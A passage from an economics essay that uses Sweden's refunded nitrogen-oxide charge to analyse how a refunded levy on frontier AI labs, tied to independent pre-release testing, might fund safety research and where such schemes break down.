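A government can also charge for a harmful activity and return the revenue to those who pay. Since 1992, Sweden has charged large combustion plants for each kilogram of nitrogen oxides they emit, because these gases acidify lakes and damage health. The plants get nearly all the money back, in proportion to the useful energy they produce, so a plant gains if it emits less per unit of energy than the average plant.

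The Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025) reports that 288 facilities owed about SEK 573 million for 2024, at SEK 50 per kilogram of nitrogen oxides, and that the refund was SEK 8.61 per megawatt-hour. A plant that produced 100,000 megawatt-hours therefore received SEK 861,000. If it emitted 0.10 kilograms per megawatt-hour, it paid SEK 500,000 and gained SEK 361,000. If it emitted 0.25 kilograms, it paid SEK 1.25 million and lost SEK 389,000. Of the 415 production units, 113 were net recipients and 302 were net payers.

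Refunding Sweden's NOx charge eased a problem that a pool of frontier labs would also face. Continuous measurement was expensive, so the charge could cover only large plants, and an ordinary tax would have put them at a disadvantage against smaller ones. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner (2009), in *Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge*, explain that the refund reduced this disadvantage and weakened political resistance, which allowed a much higher charge. The refund also shrinks the jump in costs at the entry threshold, now 25 gigawatt-hours a year. A plant with average emissions that grows past the threshold gets back about as much as it pays, apart from the cost of measurement.

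Emissions per unit of energy fell by 40% in the first three years and by half between 1992 and 2007, while the regulated plants' energy output rose by 77%, partly because the scheme expanded to smaller plants. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner report that about a third of the early reductions cost the plants little or nothing, because operators only had to tune the combustion process. Chemical and food plants cut emissions less than would have been profitable. Their costs implied that the most profitable level was about 100 kilograms per gigawatt-hour, but they emitted 235, possibly because managers paid less attention to energy as a side activity.

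Plants also had individual emission limits, so the charge was not the only cause, but a rough comparison suggests that it mattered. According to the Swedish EPA, nitrogen oxides from industrial combustion have halved since 1990, while those from industrial processes outside the scheme have fallen by only about 18%. Progress has largely stopped since the 2010s. The rate stayed at SEK 40 until 2008 and has been SEK 50 since. By 2008, inflation had eroded more than a quarter of the original rate's value.

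### What an AI lab would pay for

Sweden could measure both the harm and the useful output. For AI developers, the closest equivalent of emissions would be the danger a lab creates, which nobody can measure. A charge on accidents would come too late for the worst ones, and a charge on failed safety tests would give labs a reason to want easy tests. Spending on capability research is easier to measure but only loosely related to danger. Revenue is the obvious measure of useful output.

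Suppose A spends $12 billion a year on capability research, B $6 billion and C $4 billion. A pool charges 10% of this spending and refunds the money in proportion to revenue.

| Lab | Charge | Refund | Net result | Effective charge on the next dollar of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.2 billion | $1.32 billion | +$120 million | 4% |
| B | $600 million | $660 million | +$60 million | 7% |
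| C | $400 million | $220 million | −$180 million | 9% |

The last column follows from the formal model in *Market Power and Output-Based Refunding of Environmental Policy Revenues* (Fischer, 2003). A firm with a share h of total output gets back that share of anything extra it pays, so a charge of t acts on it like a charge of t(1 − h). A monopolist would get everything back and have no reason to change. This hardly mattered in Sweden, because no single owner ever produced more than 12% of the energy. It matters a great deal with three labs, and the largest lab faces the lowest effective charge.

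Slowing the leader less could widen its lead. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead lets the winner be more careful, so this is not entirely bad for safety. But C's contributions would help its larger rivals stay ahead of it.

Refunding by revenue would also reward speed. If A takes $5 billion of revenue from its rivals by releasing a model early, its refund rises by $110 million, or 2.2 cents for each dollar it takes. Spending another dollar on research adds 4 cents to A's net charges. The scheme therefore encourages any research that wins A more than about $1.80 of its rivals' revenue per dollar spent, which is the kind of research a pool might aim to slow down.

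This is one form of a general drawback of refunds by output share. In *Rebating Environmental Policy Revenues*, Fischer describes such a refund as a tax on emissions combined with a subsidy to output, so firms cut pollution more by becoming cleaner and less by producing less. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner estimate the resulting waste at only about 3% of the Swedish scheme's total cost. That may be acceptable for electricity, but a policy for AI may aim to have developers produce less for a while.

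The pool could instead give each lab an equal refund of $733 million. The effective charge would then be 6.7% for all three, and a lab would get no extra refund for earning more revenue, but A could collect two refunds by splitting into two labs. Or the pool could fix the refund per dollar of revenue in advance, so that a lab's own research spending didn't affect it. Fischer shows that this restores the full charge for large firms. If A then cut its research by $1 billion, it would save $100 million instead of $40 million, but the pool would be $100 million short.

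### Why no formula can do everything

When each lab alone knows what a project is worth to it, no pool can, in general, pay for every project worth its cost while also balancing its budget and leaving each lab free to stay out. This mathematical limit is part of the reason every scheme so far gives something up.

Suppose two labs are considering a shared testing facility that costs $100 million. Each values it at either $90 million or $20 million, with equal probability, and only that lab knows which. The facility is worth building unless both labs value it at $20 million.

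If both values are high, either lab could claim a value of $20 million and the facility would still go ahead, since $90 million plus $20 million exceeds the cost. The pool therefore can't charge either lab more than $20 million without giving it a reason to lie, so it collects $40 million and is $60 million short. If only one lab's value is high, the facility wouldn't go ahead if that lab claimed a low value, so the pool can charge it $90 million and the other lab $20 million, for a surplus of $10 million. The shortfall occurs a quarter of the time and the surplus half of the time, so the pool loses $10 million on average. A more sophisticated payment rule wouldn't reduce this loss, even if honesty only has to be each lab's best choice on average.

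Several theorems generalise the example:

- Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont, in *Incentives in Public Decision-Making* (1979), considered schemes in which honesty is the best policy whatever the others say. If people's valuations can take any form, no such scheme can always make the efficient decision and always balance its budget, even when participation is compulsory.
- Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), required honesty to pay only on average. They showed that a buyer and a seller with independent private values cannot always make every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy if both are free to walk away and the ranges of their possible values overlap.
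- Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), showed that efficiency and a balanced budget are compatible if participation is compulsory, honesty has to pay only on average and the members' private values are independent.

These conditions suggest some ways to avoid the conflict. In the example, a government could add $10 million on average, or require both labs to take part. The labs could also accept sometimes missing a worthwhile project. If both knew that the facility was worth at least $50 million to each, they could split the cost. Falkinger's mechanism avoids the conflict by preventing its members from leaving.

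A large number of members can also help. *Strength in Numbers* (2021) describes a voluntary scheme that comes close to efficiency and a balanced expected budget as membership grows, provided that the project's cost grows more slowly than the square root of the number of members. For example, if membership grows a hundredfold, the cost must grow less than tenfold. The scheme might suit a fund with thousands of contributors, but it doesn't help a group of three labs.

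### A complete scheme for three labs

The following scheme combines several of these designs to illustrate the trade-offs. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has proposed or tested it.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Base | Worldwide AI revenue each year, including sales by affiliates and outside partners |
| Schedule | A flat 5% from the first dollar |
| Payout | One point pays for published safety research. The lab gets the other four points back a year later if its new models have completed a 90-day independent test before release |
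| Entry | The scheme starts once A, B and C have all signed, and other developers can join later on the same terms |
| Audit | The pool hires an auditor to check sales and test records every year |

A lab that completes part of the 90 days gets the same fraction of its refund, so the payment has no notch. The table assumes that every lab completes its tests and that each dollar of research is worth 90 cents to A, 45 cents to B and 15 cents to C, as in the first example of a common fund.

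| Lab | Pays in | Gets back | Net cost | Value of the research | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3 billion | $2.4 billion | $600 million | $900 million | $300 million |
| B | $1.5 billion | $1.2 billion | $300 million | $450 million | $150 million |
| C | $500 million | $400 million | $100 million | $150 million | $50 million |

For a lab that completes its tests, an extra dollar of ordinary sales costs 1 cent, so the scheme hardly discourages useful products. But skipping a test is expensive. In the earlier example, A's net gain from releasing a model three months early was $2 billion, or about $22 million a day if spread evenly over 90 days. Each skipped day costs A about $27 million of its refund, so A waits.

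Forfeited refunds have to leave the group, for example by going to the public treasury. If they went into the research fund, A would get back 90 cents of every dollar it lost, and its $2.4 billion penalty would in effect be only $240 million.

The audit follows Swedish practice. Plants declare their emissions and energy every year, and an accredited laboratory checks their instruments at least once a year. The Swedish EPA can correct declarations up to six years later, according to its *Environmental charge for emissions of nitrogen oxides*. A plant that breaks the measurement rules has to use an estimate that puts its emissions higher. Similarly, an AI lab that could not document a day of testing would lose the refund for that day. Sweden spends about 2% of the charge's revenue on administration. At that rate the audit would cost about $100 million a year, which would cut research to $900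 million and C's gain to $35 million.

**Splitting.** Dividing A into two equal firms saves nothing, because both halves pay the same flat rate. But A could put its frontier research into a small subsidiary with $2 billion of revenue, which would forfeit only $80 million if it released a model early. The grouping rule must therefore cover tests as well as revenue, so that a shortcut by any affiliate reduces the whole group's refund. The rule would no longer apply to the subsidiary if A sold it. To close that gap, A would also have to lose its refund for selling untested models made by others.

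Labs contribute cash, so they gain nothing by relabelling product work as safety research. They could still avoid a test by calling a new model a minor update. The auditor would have to compare each version with the last one it tested, because otherwise a lab could release a large improvement as a series of small, untested updates.

**Exit.** If C left and the others continued, it would save $100 million a year in net dues and lose $15 million in research benefit, gaining $85 million a year. But it would forfeit a $400 million refund, which would take almost five years to recover. B would gain $165 million a year but forfeit $1.2 billion, which would take about seven years to recover. If A left, B and C would do better to close the fund, so A would have nothing to free-ride on.

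The delayed refund only influences labs that have already joined. C does better by staying out if A and B go ahead without it. They might do so despite the assurance rule, since A would still gain $210 million and B $105 million. C also knows better than anyone what the research is worth to it. It could claim that a dollar returns only 8 cents, which would put its dues above its benefit, and the others couldn't tell whether it was bluffing.

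The scheme is also weak against a very large prize. A winner that had completed its tests would pay only $1 billion of its extra $40 billion in yearly profit. A lab that thought it could win by skipping the tests would not stay in the scheme for a $2.4 billion refund. Taking a large part of the prize would require much higher rates, which would again discourage ordinary products.

**A new entrant.** Suppose lab D, with revenue of $5 billion, reaches the frontier. If it joins, it pays $250 million and gets $200 million back. Nobody would found a lab just to collect refunds, as they might if the pool divided them equally. But the risk of losing $200 million would not deter D from taking a shortcut worth $2 billion, and the risk of losing $400 million would not deter C. A minimum deposit of $2.4 billion for every lab would be large enough, but it would equal almost half of D's revenue, so D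 would probably not join, and could then release models without the 90-day test.
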